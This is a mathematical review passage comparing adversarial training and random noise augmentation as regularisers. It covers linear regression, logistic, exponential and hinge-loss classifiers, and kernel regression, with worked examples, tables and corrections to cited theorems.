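The penalty has the same form as the adaptive variance. The sample weights have no counterpart in the method of Li and colleagues. They grow without limit as residuals approach zero, which makes an exact fit possible. The reweighting algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues updates both the sample weights and the penalty weights.

With enough re-tuning, weighted noise can therefore approach the adversary's solution. This provides a way to compute that solution but little insight into what ordinary noise augmentation does. Li and Liu compare their method to local quadratic approximation, an older technique that solves penalised regressions through a series of quadratic problems. The re-tuned noise also changes with the model, so it lacks the independence from the model that distinguished noise from an adversary.

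### Choosing the radius and the noise variance

Analysts usually choose a penalty's strength by cross-validation, fitting the model at many strengths on part of the data and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. This takes time and can be unreliable on small datasets, so a rule that gives the strength directly would be useful. Such a rule requires knowing the label-noise level for the lasso, but not for adversarial training with an ℓ∞ adversary.

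Let the labels again be yᵢ = bᵀxᵢ + ζᵢ, with true coefficients b and label noise ζ. The prediction error here is (1/n)‖X(β − b)‖₂², the average squared difference between the fitted values and the noiseless ones. Ribeiro and colleagues give these two guarantees:

| Method | Required strength | Bound on the prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso with penalty λ‖β‖₁ | λ > 3‖Xᵀζ‖∞/n | 8λ‖b‖₁ |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | ε > 3‖Xᵀζ‖∞/‖ζ‖₁ | 8ε‖b‖₁(‖ζ‖₁/n + 10ε‖b‖₁) |

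If the label noise becomes ten times larger, so does the required lasso penalty, but the required radius stays the same because the noise appears in both its numerator and its denominator. The square-root Lasso has the same advantage. For Gaussian label noise with standard deviation τ and inputs with entries of at most M, a lasso penalty proportional to Mτ√(log d/n) is enough with high probability, and so is a radius proportional to M√(log d/n). Both methods then have an error bound of order Mτ√(log d/n) for a fixed b and large n.

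The cross term makes this possible. At a small radius, it acts as a lasso penalty of strength 2εm, where m is the mean absolute residual. This strength grows with τ because m does.

Xie and Huo (2024) proved a faster rate for sparse problems in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*. If only k of the true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated, the error is of order k·log d/n, the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. For features with a mean square of at most 1, their radius is about 5.5·√(log d/n), which also does not depend on τ.

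The constants in these theorems are too large for direct use. With 60 samples and 200 features, Xie and Huo's radius is about 1.6. If the labels look roughly Gaussian, the zero threshold for such features cannot be much above 1.25, so training with that radius would set every coefficient to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise found the factor of 3 in their theorem too conservative.

The default radius that Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2024 omits the factor. They draw many vectors g of standard Gaussian noise, compute ‖Xᵀg‖∞/‖g‖₁ for each and take the 95th percentile. Each ratio is the zero threshold that would apply if g were the labels, so at the default radius, pure Gaussian noise labels would give an all-zero solution 95% of the time. The scale of g cancels, so the calculation needs only the inputs.

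Nothing similar is available for the variance of random input noise. Suppose the features are uncorrelated in the sample, with mean square 1. Ridge regression then divides each least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ, and the value that minimises the expected prediction error is

λ = σ² = dτ²/(n‖b‖₂²).

If the standard deviation of the label noise doubles, the best σ² becomes four times as large. An analyst who adds input noise to improve predictions must therefore estimate the label noise and the size of the true coefficients, or cross-validate. The best σ² depends on how much the model would otherwise overfit the labels, so knowing how accurately the inputs were measured is not enough to choose it.

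A Euclidean adversary only partly solves this problem. With Gaussian data and a small fixed radius, its effective ridge strength is about 0.8·εs/‖β‖₂, where s is the root-mean-square residual. This strength therefore grows roughly in proportion to τ, which is too slow because the best ridge penalty grows with τ². The guarantees in the table apply to the ℓ∞ adversary, whose penalty needs to grow only in proportion to τ.

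### Predicting a wheat trait from genes

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on genetic data from 504 wheat lines, using half for training and half for testing. They predicted one continuous trait from 1,000 to 16,000 genetic markers, drawing five random samples of markers at each size. They chose the best penalty or radius for each method by grid search. Ridge regression represents noise augmentation in this comparison.

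With 1,000 markers, the tuned lasso and the tuned ℓ∞ adversary predicted much better than the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator. As the number of markers grew, the three became quite similar, and so did ridge regression, the Euclidean adversary and the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator. But with 16,000 markers, the adversarial training error still dropped suddenly to zero as the radius decreased, while the ridge and lasso training errors declined slowly.

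The choice of norm still mattered. The minimum-ℓ2 interpolator predicted better than the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator with 1,000 markers, but worse with many more. Whether a method fit the labels exactly or only closely made little difference to prediction on these data once there were many markers, but replacing an ℓ∞ adversary with isotropic noise could affect it.

The wheat data also provided a test of setting the radius without knowing the label-noise level. In the 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues set the radius to 0.5·‖Xᵀg‖∞/‖g‖₁ for a random Gaussian g, and ℓ∞ adversarial training performed comparably to a lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation. They had chosen the factor 0.5 empirically, so some tuning remained. With the later default radius, which has no such factor, adversarial training reached a median R² (the share of the trait's variance that the model explains) of 0.35, against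 0.38 for the cross-validated lasso. The interquartile ranges, 0.27 to 0.46 and 0.27 to 0.41, largely overlap.

Ribeiro and colleagues found similarly close results on other regression datasets. In their later work on kernel regression, adversarial training with a default radius matched or outperformed cross-validated kernel ridge regression. They also attacked the linear models at test time by shifting every input coordinate by up to 0.2. The adversarially trained model had a higher R² than the lasso on all seven datasets tested. The gap was largest for abalone (0.18 against −0.37) and smallest for diamonds (0.64 against 0.61).

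## Classification: how the loss function changes the comparison

Squared loss penalises predictions that are too high as well as too low, but in classification only errors in one direction matter. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a linear classifier predict the sign of βᵀx. The margin of training point i is zᵢ = yᵢβᵀxᵢ. It is positive when the classifier is right, and the larger it is, the larger the change in the input needed to flip the prediction. The losses considered here are convex functions ℓ(z) that never increase as the margin grows.

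### A shift and a spread

An adversary of radius ε can lower a margin by at most ε‖β‖\*, and lowering a margin never reduces the loss. The worst loss at point i is therefore

ℓ(zᵢ − ε‖β‖\*),

as Ribeiro and colleagues prove for all losses of this kind. Every margin falls by the same amount. In regression, the direction of the attack depends on the sign of the residual, which can change during training, but here it depends only on the label and β.

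Gaussian noise with S = σ²I changes the margin from zᵢ to zᵢ + σ‖β‖₂g, where g is a standard normal variable. Noise augmentation averages the loss over this normal distribution of margins, centred on zᵢ.

For small perturbations, a Taylor expansion shows that the adversary's shift adds about ε‖β‖\* times the steepness of the loss at zᵢ, and the noise adds about ½σ²‖β‖₂² times its curvature. Squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, which is why noise gives an exact ridge penalty in regression. The curvature of most classification losses varies, so the noise penalty depends on the margins as well as on β.

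The adversary's shift can be large. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when an adversary could change each pixel by 0.25. They also compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty. The penalty stays at full strength however well the model fits, whereas the adversary's shift acts inside the loss and adds little to it once the margins are large. For this reason they call the ℓ1 penalty more "worst case" than adversarial training.

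### Exponential loss: the same path on every dataset

With the exponential loss ℓ(z) = exp(−z), used in the boosting method AdaBoost, both costs have a closed form. Let L(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ) be the loss on the clean data. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, average the exponential loss over several kinds of noise. For isotropic Gaussian noise, their formula gives

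L(β) · exp(σ²‖β‖₂²/2).

For a Euclidean adversary, every exponent rises by ε‖β‖₂, which gives

L(β) · exp(ε‖β‖₂).

Neither paper derived here compares the two expressions, but the comparison is a short calculation. Taking logarithms does not move the minimisers, so noise augmentation minimises log L(β) + σ²‖β‖₂²/2 and adversarial training minimises log L(β) + ε‖β‖₂. At a nonzero β, setting the gradients to zero gives

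−∇log L(β) = σ²β and −∇log L(β) = εβ/‖β‖₂.

The two conditions are the same when σ² = ε/‖β‖₂. Because log L is convex, any β that satisfies either condition minimises the corresponding objective. Every nonzero, finite adversarial solution is therefore a noise solution with this variance, and every nonzero noise solution is an adversarial solution with radius σ²‖β‖₂.

This match holds for any data because, under exponential loss, a shift multiplies every sample's loss by the same factor and leaves the relative weights unchanged. In regression, the cross term weights samples unequally, and this effect cancels only for special data.

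Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved a related result for the adversary alone. When the radius is large enough for a finite solution to exist, that solution also minimises the clean loss plus a multiple of ‖β‖\*. The multiple is ε times the clean loss at the solution. (The published proof uses the adversarial loss instead, which makes the multiple too large by a factor of exp(ε‖β‖\*).)

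For example, take the points (2, 0) with label +1 and (0, −1) with label −1, and a classifier without an intercept.

| Radius ε | Adversarial solution β | Matching noise variance σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.894 | No finite solution | None |
| 0.90 | (2.47, 3.81) | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | (0.62, 0.60) | 1.10 |
| 1.00 | (0.32, 0.24) | 2.47 |
| 1.118 or more | (0, 0) | None (infinite) |

All noise variances, from tiny to huge, correspond to adversarial radii between 0.894 and 1.118, so no variance matches a radius of 0.5. The upper limit is the length of the average of yᵢxᵢ. Beyond it, the adversary's effect outweighs any improvement in fit. The variance that matches a radius ε equals ε² only when ε‖β‖₂ = 1, which means the adversary lowers every margin by exactly 1.

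Unlike in linear regression, the shape of the noise now matters. If a coefficient is 1 and the noise in its coordinate has variance 1, a coin flip between +1 and −1 multiplies the expected loss by 1.54, Gaussian noise by 1.65 and Laplace noise by 2. Laplace noise has heavier tails, and with this variance it makes the expected loss infinite once the coefficient reaches √2. The path still matches that of a Euclidean adversary for any noise whose distribution is the same in every direction, provided the solutions are finite. Independent coin-flip or Laplace noise in each coordinate penalises some directions of β more than others, so its path generally differs.

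### When a hyperplane separates the classes

The first row of the table reflects a general property of separable data, which some β classifies without error. The margin γ of such a dataset is the greatest distance, measured in the adversary's norm, that a linear boundary can keep from every training point while classifying them all correctly. In the example, γ is 0.894 for the Euclidean norm.

If ε is below γ, some direction of β classifies every point correctly even after the attack. Scaling β up then increases all the shifted margins, so the exponential loss approaches zero without reaching it. Li and colleagues show that it has no finite minimiser. The same is true of logistic loss. Adversarial regression below its interpolation threshold also fits the training data perfectly, but with finite coefficients.

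With Gaussian noise, a finite minimiser always exists here, however small the variance. The noise has some chance of pushing any point across the boundary, and the loss at such a point increases as β grows, so making β very large raises the average loss. This depends on the noise being unbounded. If the largest possible length of the noise is strictly below γ, the average loss is no greater than under an adversary with that radius, and again no finite minimiser exists. Two noise distributions with the same second-moment matrix can therefore differ in whether training has a finite minimiser.

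When there is no finite solution, the outcome depends on the training algorithm. Earlier work had shown that under ordinary gradient descent on separable data, β grows without bound while its direction approaches that of the boundary farthest from the nearest points. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a Euclidean radius below γ approaches the same direction. Under exponential loss, the noise solution is finite and its direction also approaches this one as σ² falls to zero, so the two rules have the same limiting classifier.

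Adversarial training can converge in direction faster than ordinary training. Li and colleagues give a bound on the error in direction that falls roughly as 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. However, the faster rate requires a radius closer to γ when more steps are planned, so the user needs to know γ quite precisely. At a fixed radius, their argument gives only a 1/log T rate. In a test with four points in the plane and a radius of 0.95γ, adversarial training reduced the clean loss much faster than ordinary training did.

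The limiting direction differs for other norms. For an ℓ∞ adversary, Li and colleagues found that gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest Euclidean margin after the worst attack. As ε approaches γ, this becomes the boundary hardest to cross by changing all coordinates at once. The limiting direction under shrinking isotropic Gaussian noise does not depend on the attack.

### Logistic loss: which samples count

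Logistic regression assigns a probability to each label. Let p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) be the probability it gives to the correct one. The loss is −log p, its steepness is 1 − p and its curvature is p(1 − p). To leading order, the penalties at one training point are

noise: ½σ²‖β‖₂² p(1 − p), adversary: ε‖β‖\*(1 − p).

The second-order term in the adversarial penalty is ½ε²‖β‖\*² p(1 − p). With a Euclidean adversary and σ = ε, this term equals the noise penalty, so the adversarial penalty adds the first-order term, much as it adds the cross term in regression.

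| Probability of the correct label | Noise weight p(1 − p) | Adversarial weight 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The noise penalty is largest for points near the boundary, where the classifier is unsure, while the adversarial penalty is largest for points that the classifier gets confidently wrong. A mislabelled example far from the boundary therefore adds almost nothing to the noise penalty but nearly the maximum to the adversarial one.

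The weights are almost equal for confident, correct predictions because logistic loss is close to exponential loss at large margins. If all the margins stay large after perturbation, the matching rule for exponential loss should hold approximately. We have no reason to expect it to hold when many points lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

The noise formula comes from *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013), which also proves that the exact penalty, without any expansion, does not depend on the labels. The label appears only in a term of the logistic loss that is linear in x, and zero-mean noise leaves the average of that term unchanged. Wager, Wang and Liang could therefore use unlabelled inputs as well to estimate the penalty, and in document classification this consistently improved on noise training with labelled data alone. The adversarial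 weight 1 − p depends on the label, so unlabelled data cannot be used to estimate it in the same way.

Wager and colleagues found that the expansion is generally accurate, but overestimates the penalty near p = 0.5 and underestimates it for very confident predictions. For instance, if the noise in the margin has a standard deviation of 1, the true penalty at z = 0 is about 0.113 and the formula gives 0.125. At z = 5, the true penalty is about 0.0042 and the formula gives 0.0033.

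The expected logistic loss has no closed form, so van der Maaten and colleagues also derived computable upper bounds to minimise instead. For Gaussian noise, the simplest bound is the logistic loss at margin zᵢ − σ²‖β‖₂²/2. It replaces the spread in the margin with a shift like an adversary's, except that this shift grows with the square of ‖β‖₂. Minimising the bound still doesn't generally give an adversarial solution, because a shift changes the relative weights of the samples under logistic loss.

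The weights p(1 − p) have a further effect if the noise depends on the input. Dropout, a form of random masking, does not perturb features that are already zero, whereas isotropic noise perturbs every feature. Wager and colleagues show that dropout therefore penalises a rare feature only lightly if the classifier is confident whenever the feature is present. They simulated data with 50 rare, useful features and 1,000 useless ones. On test examples that contained a useful feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with a ridge penalty. Over all test examples, it was 55% with dropout and 53% with ridge.

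### Support vector machines with a shared budget

A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), which is zero when the margin z is above 1 and increases linearly as z falls below 1. The standard SVM also penalises the size of β. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that an adversary with a shared budget has exactly the same effect as this penalty.

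In the main case of their theorem, the adversary may move the training inputs by any δ₁, …, δₙ whose lengths add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data, the worst total hinge loss is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ) + c‖β‖\*.

The equality holds for every β and every intercept, so the two objectives are the same, not just their solutions. Moving a point by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖·‖β‖\*, so the total increase cannot exceed c‖β‖\*. Because the data are not separable, every classifier misclassifies at least one point, and using the whole perturbation budget on that point raises the total loss by exactly c‖β‖\*.

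The adversary therefore gains nothing by dividing the budget among samples, so the theorem covers a family of perturbation sets. Each set must include every way of applying the whole budget to one sample, and may also include any splits whose total stays within the budget.

On separable data, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case hinge loss, because the adversary may waste part of its budget on points whose margins are well above 1. Take a single point x = 1 with label +1, no intercept and c = 0.5. The worst-case hinge loss is zero for every β of 2 or more, but the penalised loss is smallest at β = 1. The same problem affects kernel SVMs when the perturbations act on the feature vectors, because some common kernels, including the Gaussian, make any set of distinct inputs separable.

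Adversarial training gives each sample its own radius instead. Every point with a margin of 1 or less then adds ε‖β‖\* to the total loss, and points with margins slightly above 1 add part of that amount. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on how many points have small margins, which changes with β. Xu and colleagues considered such per-sample limits too conservative because they let the adversary apply the worst perturbation to every sample at once. If each of n samples may move by c, the total movement can reach nc.

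Random noise does not give the SVM penalty either. Suppose Gaussian input noise perturbs each margin with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average hinge loss then rises by 0.2 at a margin of 1, where the loss has its kink, but by only 0.004 at a margin of 0. An adversary that lowers margins by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss at both. Noise has little effect where the hinge loss is a straight line, because the increases and decreases in loss cancel on average.

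Xu and colleagues connect the penalty to noise through a bound. If the total length of the random perturbations stays below c with 95% probability, then the hinge loss on the noisy data is no greater than the penalised loss with at least that probability. Choosing c this way is safe but can be very conservative. In 784 dimensions, the total length of isotropic Gaussian noise is about 28nσ, so the penalty c‖β‖₂ is about 28nσ‖β‖₂. This is about 70 times the most that the noise can add to the average total hinge loss, which is 0.4nσ‖β‖₂.

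### Matching the penalty to the attack

An analyst can also add an explicit penalty to adversarial training and choose its norm. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) works out which norm gives the lowest error under attack when the number of samples n and the dimension d are both large, in a fixed ratio. It assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs and labels from a linear rule, possibly with noise. In this limit, the error depends on only three properties of the trained β: its alignment with the true coefficients, its Euclidean length and its dual norm.

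Under ℓ∞ attacks with few samples per dimension, an ℓ1 penalty gave a lower error than an ℓ2 penalty when each was tuned to its best strength. The ℓ1 norm is the dual of the attack norm, so penalising the ℓ1 norm of the weights directly limits how far the adversary can shift the margins. The error was lower because there were fewer correctly classified points that the adversary could push across the decision boundary. With more data or weaker attacks, the advantage shrank or disappeared.

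Vilucchio and colleagues also tried penalties of the form Σⱼ|βⱼ|ʳ with as many samples as dimensions. As the attack radius grew from near zero, the best exponent r moved smoothly from 2 to 1. The dual norm is therefore not the best penalty for weak attacks, at least on Gaussian data.

They did not test noise augmentation, but their results suggest when it could serve as the extra penalty. For attacks limited by an ellipsoid instead of a cube, the best penalty they compared was the squared dual norm, which is quadratic in β. Noise with the matching second-moment matrix produces this penalty exactly under squared loss, but only approximately, and with the weights p(1 − p), under logistic loss. For strong ℓ∞ attacks with scarce data, the ℓ1 penalty is better. No fixed distribution of additive noise produces an ℓ1 penalty under squared loss, and small noise does not produce one under logistic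 loss either.

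## Kernel regression with very small perturbations: the 2023 limit theorem

In linear regression, adversarial and random perturbations give different losses because of the cross term, which multiplies each absolute residual by the size of the coefficients. A kernel model flexible enough to fit every label can reduce the residuals to zero, which removes the cross term. Zhang and Li used this to prove that the two methods have the same limit as the perturbations shrink. They also argued that this limit can be worse than ordinary kernel regression if the ridge penalty is too weak. They wanted to explain overfitting in adversarially trained neural networks, where after a certain point further training lowers the adversarial loss on the training data but raises it on test data.

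Zhang and Li add the kernel ridge penalty λ‖f‖² to the squared-loss objectives of noise augmentation and of adversarial training with a Euclidean radius ε. The noise is ε times a vector drawn from a fixed zero-mean distribution. The kernel must be smooth enough that moving an input by a small δ changes its feature vector linearly in δ, up to an error of order ‖δ‖². The dataset stays fixed while ε and λ both go to zero, and the limits of the two learned functions depend on how λ compares with ε².

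### How the cross term disappears

Near a training point, f(xᵢ + δ) is approximately f(xᵢ) + δᵀ∇f(xᵢ). Each point therefore behaves like a small linear model with its own coefficient vector, the gradient ∇f(xᵢ). With residual rᵢ, the average loss under noise is about

rᵢ² + ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀS∇f(xᵢ),

and the worst-case loss is about

(|rᵢ| + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂)².

If rᵢ is zero, the worst-case loss is ε²‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂², which is exactly the penalty from noise with S = ε²I. (In d dimensions, such noise is typically √d times as long as the adversary's perturbation.)

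Under noise, the residuals are nonzero but shrink roughly in proportion to λ + ε², which is too small to affect the limit. Adversarial training usually makes the fit exact. If f changes from fitting point i exactly to missing its label by a small amount h, the cross term adds 2εh‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂/n to the loss. The change can reduce the ridge penalty by an amount of order λh and the gradient penalty by an amount of order ε²h. When λ is much smaller than ε, the increase is larger than these reductions, so the exact fit has lower loss. The same mechanism produced an interpolation threshold in linear models. It requires a nonzero gradient at xᵢ, but where the gradient is zero, the residual is again too small to affect the limit.

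Small residuals also make the second-derivative term in Bishop's expansion negligible at every point, so it can be dropped.

### The common limit

What remains is to choose among the functions that fit all the labels. Let f₀ be the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the solution of kernel ridge regression without perturbations as λ goes to zero. Every other exact fit is f₀ + h, where h is zero at all the training inputs. Because f₀ is a weighted sum of the training points' feature vectors, it is orthogonal to any such h, and ‖f₀ + h‖² = ‖f₀‖² + ‖h‖². After division by ε², both rules therefore minimise

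(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f₀(xᵢ) + ∇h(xᵢ)‖₂² + (λ/ε²)‖h‖²

over the functions h that vanish at the data. The first part rewards h for cancelling the slope of f₀ at the training points, and the second charges for the size of h. Only the ratio λ/ε² affects the answer.

The problem is quadratic, so the solution has a formula. Let G be the operator for which ⟨f, Gf⟩ is the mean squared gradient of f at the training points, and let P be the projection onto functions that vanish there. Setting the derivative to zero gives

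h = −(PGP + (λ/ε²)I)⁻¹PGf₀.

If λ/ε² is very large, the inverse is close to zero and the limit is f₀. If λ/ε² is very small, h makes the gradients at the data as small as they can be in an exact fit.

The theorem statement in Zhang and Li's preprint contains two errors. It has a plus sign in front of the correction, which would make the gradients larger, and its list of special cases swaps the two extremes, so that a λ much smaller than ε² appears to give f₀. A lemma in the proof has the correct minus sign, and the discussion after the theorems assigns the extremes correctly.

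The correction is zero for the linear kernel and appears only when the kernel allows nonlinear functions. With the linear kernel, the coefficient vector of f₀ is a combination of the training inputs. Any linear h that vanishes at those inputs has a coefficient vector perpendicular to that of f₀, so adding h cannot reduce the gradient. Training with noise and training against a Euclidean adversary therefore both approach the minimum-norm interpolator at every ratio of λ to ε², which agrees with the earlier results for linear regression.

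### How small the ridge penalty may be

Theorem 1 covers noise. It bounds the distance in RKHS norm between the trained function and the limit formula by a constant times

ε³/λ + ε,

so the formula is accurate when λ is much larger than ε³. (The theorem starts from the ridge solution at λ instead of f₀, but the two converge as λ goes to zero.) Theorem 2 covers the adversary. Its bound is a constant times ε^2.5/λ, and it applies when λ is well below ε. The constants depend on the kernel and the training inputs.

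The upper bound on λ ensures that adversarial training fits the data exactly. Above it, the reduction in the ridge penalty can outweigh the cross term, and the trained function may leave residuals. Exceeding the bound affects the formula's accuracy more than the limiting function, because both rules still converge to f₀ as λ goes to zero, provided λ is much larger than ε².

The lower limit comes from replacing f by its linear approximation near each point. Zhang and Li show that the worst perturbation for f can differ from the worst one for the approximation by a distance of order ε^1.5. This changes the slope of the objective by up to ε times that distance, or ε^2.5. In some directions, only the ridge penalty constrains the function, because its values and gradients at the data do not change. The objective has a curvature of order λ there, so an error of ε^2.5 in its slope can move the solution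 by ε^2.5/λ.

| Size of λ | Common limit of noise and a Euclidean adversary |
|---|---|
| Much larger than ε² | The minimum-norm interpolator f₀ |
| Proportional to ε² | f₀ with its slopes at the data partly reduced |
| Between ε^2.5 and ε² | The exact fit with the smallest slopes at the data |
| Smaller still | Proved only for the values and slopes at the data |

The last row comes from the second part of each theorem. If the kernel allows it, then for λ much smaller than ε², the trained function has the right values at the training points and almost no slope there, with an error of at most a constant times √(ε² + λ/ε²). This result does not determine the function between the points.

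The result probably holds for a wider range of λ than the proof covers. Once a function fits the labels and is flat at the data, the largest terms left in the loss are of order ε⁴. The ridge penalty should therefore select the same function until λ falls to about ε⁴.

### Flat at the data, steep in between

An example with two training points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), shows what the gradient penalty does. Suppose the ridge penalty is λ times the integral of f″(x)² from 0 to 1, as in cubic spline fitting. (A straight line costs nothing under this penalty, so it is not quite an RKHS norm, but the calculation is the same.) Without perturbations, the solution is the straight line f(x) = x. The gradient penalty favours smaller slopes at 0 and 1, and the cheapest way to get them is to add a multiple of a cubic:

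f(x) = x + c(3x² − 2x³ − x).

The slope is 1 − c at both data points and 1 + c/2 halfway between them. The mean squared gradient at the data is (1 − c)², and the integral of f″² is 12c². Minimising ε²(1 − c)² + 12λc² gives c = 1/(1 + 12λ/ε²).

| λ/ε² | Slope at the data | Steepest slope | Mean squared deviation from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.00003 |
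| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.0038 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1/210 ≈ 0.0048 |

In the last row, f is the cubic 3x² − 2x³. It is perfectly robust to tiny perturbations of the training inputs, but a tiny perturbation at x = 0.5 changes it by 50% more than it changes the line. With many training points on a slope, the function becomes a staircase with a flat step at each one. If the true function is smooth, both the prediction error and the largest slope are larger than without perturbations.

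A staircase had already appeared in work on why adversarial training can worsen predictions on ordinary data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) fitted cubic splines, treated as a kernel method with a ridge penalty, to a true function that is itself a staircase. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues used the same example in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). With few training points, the ordinary spline was nearly straight and had a small error. Adding perturbed copies with correct labels made the spline fit the local steps, but its predictions became very inaccurate in regions with little data. The flat steps were correct in this case, so the harm came from how the spline filled in those regions.

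Raghunathan and colleagues found the same effect in linear regression without label noise. Suppose the true coefficients of two features are (1, 0) and the training data contain no information about either, so the minimum-norm estimate is (0, 0). Adding the input (1, 1) with its correct label of 1 changes the estimate to (0.5, 0.5). This halves the error in the first coefficient but introduces an error in the second. If the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's, predictions get worse on average. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or when the data determine every coefficient.

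### Three theorems about too little regularisation

Zhang and Li then compared three strengths of the ridge penalty. They measured the mean squared prediction error and the Lipschitz constant, which is the function's largest slope. Each result applies to both noise and a Euclidean adversary, because the two have the same limit.

Theorem 3 concerns two training points close together, with a true function that is linear between them. If λ is a small enough fraction of ε², both the error and the largest slope are more than 10% higher than in standard kernel regression. If λ is a large multiple of ε² but still well below ε, both are about the same as in standard kernel regression. For some λ in between, both are lower.

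The improvement occurs because a moderate gradient penalty straightens the function between two nearby points. The minimum-norm interpolator of a typical kernel bends slightly there, which makes the slopes at the two points unequal, and unequal slopes have a larger mean square than equal slopes with the same average. A stronger penalty also flattens the function at the two points, which requires the cubic shape of the example. With a smooth kernel and points a distance r apart, a rough comparison of the terms suggests that the bend disappears once λ is below about ε²r², and that the flattening begins when λ falls to about ε²r⁴. For r = 0.1, the useful values of λ would lie between about 0.0001ε² and 0.01ε².

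(The proof of Theorem 3 gives the flattened function's mean squared error as 8/105, on an interval from −1 to 1 with labels of −1 and 1. The correct value is 2/105, which becomes 1/210 on the scale of the example above.)

Flattening the ends also increases the function's RKHS norm, by a factor of order 1/r² in this theorem. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats gradient penalties and adversarial training as ways to control an RKHS norm. In the two-point case, however, the gradients at the training points can fall to zero while the norm grows, so penalising gradients only at those points does not guarantee control of the norm.

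Theorem 4 uses the quadratic kernel a₁²xᵀx′ + a₂²(xᵀx′)², with one training input at distance 1 along each of n axes. The labels are random, and the true function is linear, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. In the printed inequalities, the intermediate λ matches standard regression and the large λ improves on it. This order must be a mistake, because the limit formula gives the standard solution for large λ/ε², and the text before the theorem describes it as very similar to Theorem 3.

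Even with the two swapped back, the theorem is still wrong when the labels average to zero. With a₁ = a₂, standard regression gives each linear term half its true coefficient and puts the other half on the squared term xᵢ². The gradient at each training point contains all n linear coefficients but only one squared term. With more than four points, a gradient penalty therefore moves weight from the linear terms to the squared ones, away from the true function. For 100 points whose labels sum to zero, the limit formula gives linear coefficients of 0.50 times the true value for large λ/ε², 0.34 at λ = ε² and 0.04 as λ/ε² goes to zero. The prediction error rises steadily as λ falls, so no intermediate value of λ improves on standard regression.

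The claim about slopes is also too strong for such labels. According to Theorem 4, at small λ the largest slope is more than twice that of standard regression with probability 1 − 6.33 × 10⁻⁵, which is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −4 and 4. But the inequality holds only if the average label is far enough from zero, and the probability of this is about 62% for a₁ = a₂ and large n. If the labels come from a distribution with a nonzero mean, the claim is correct, and the ratio of the slopes grows like √n.

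Theorem 5 applies to any smooth kernel and many random training points with noiseless labels. Its only conclusion is that a λ far below ε² gives a largest slope more than 10% above that of standard regression. The proof applies the factor of 1.5 from the two-point case to two neighbouring points, but does not show that the function between them keeps its cubic shape when there are many other points. Zhang and Li could not prove that an intermediate λ helps in this general setting and relied on experiments instead.

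### The simulations

The experiments with noise used 40 random vectors of length ε for each training point. The inputs were random unit vectors and the labels were y = x₁ + x₂². One setting had 3 dimensions, 50 training points and a Gaussian kernel, and another had 20 dimensions, 150 training points and a quadratic kernel. Over 100 repetitions of each setting, the results followed the predicted pattern. As λ rose from zero, the test error and the largest slope fell to a minimum at a λ of order ε², and then rose. When λ was too small, training with noise gave worse results than standard regression, whose results did not worsen at small λ.

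The results on MNIST were different. Zhang and Li trained on 100 images of two digits, labelled 1 and −1, and tested on 2,000. They varied λ from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷.

| Digits | Test error, λ = 10⁻¹⁴ | Lowest test error | Test error, λ = 10⁻⁷ | Standard regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 0.1615 | 0.1603 (λ = 10⁻¹²) | 0.2148 | 0.2149 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.0968 | 0.0965 (λ = 10⁻¹²) | 0.1493 | 0.1494 |
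| 1 and 6 | 0.0685 | 0.0607 (λ = 10⁻¹¹) | 0.0887 | 0.0888 |

Training with noise and the smallest λ still gave an error 23% to 35% below that of standard regression. The largest slope was also smaller, for example 3.32 against 5.81 for the digits 2 and 7. Increasing λ to its best value reduced the error by another 11% for the digits 1 and 6, but by less than 1% for the other pairs. So these data support using noise but provide little evidence that a weak ridge penalty makes it harmful.

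Zhang and Li acknowledge the mismatch and suspect numerical problems caused by very small singular values. Another likely reason is that there were too few noise vectors. Forty vectors per image cover at most 40 of the 784 input directions, so even a vanishing λ does not force the function to be flat at any image. In the simulations with 3 and 20 dimensions, 40 vectors were enough to cover every direction.

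For adversarial training, Zhang and Li had no explicit solution to compute. They ran gradient descent without a ridge penalty in the three-dimensional setting and recorded the test error along the way, since stopping early acts as a form of regularisation. The adversary chose the worst vector from a random list instead of searching the whole ball. The average test error over 50 runs fell from 0.238 after 10 steps to 0.136 after 1,000, and then rose to 0.151 after 30,000. This fits the theory, though the rise is modest. (The slopes reported for these runs, about 0.03, cannot be on the same scale as the data, because the true function has a slope of at least 1 everywhere.)

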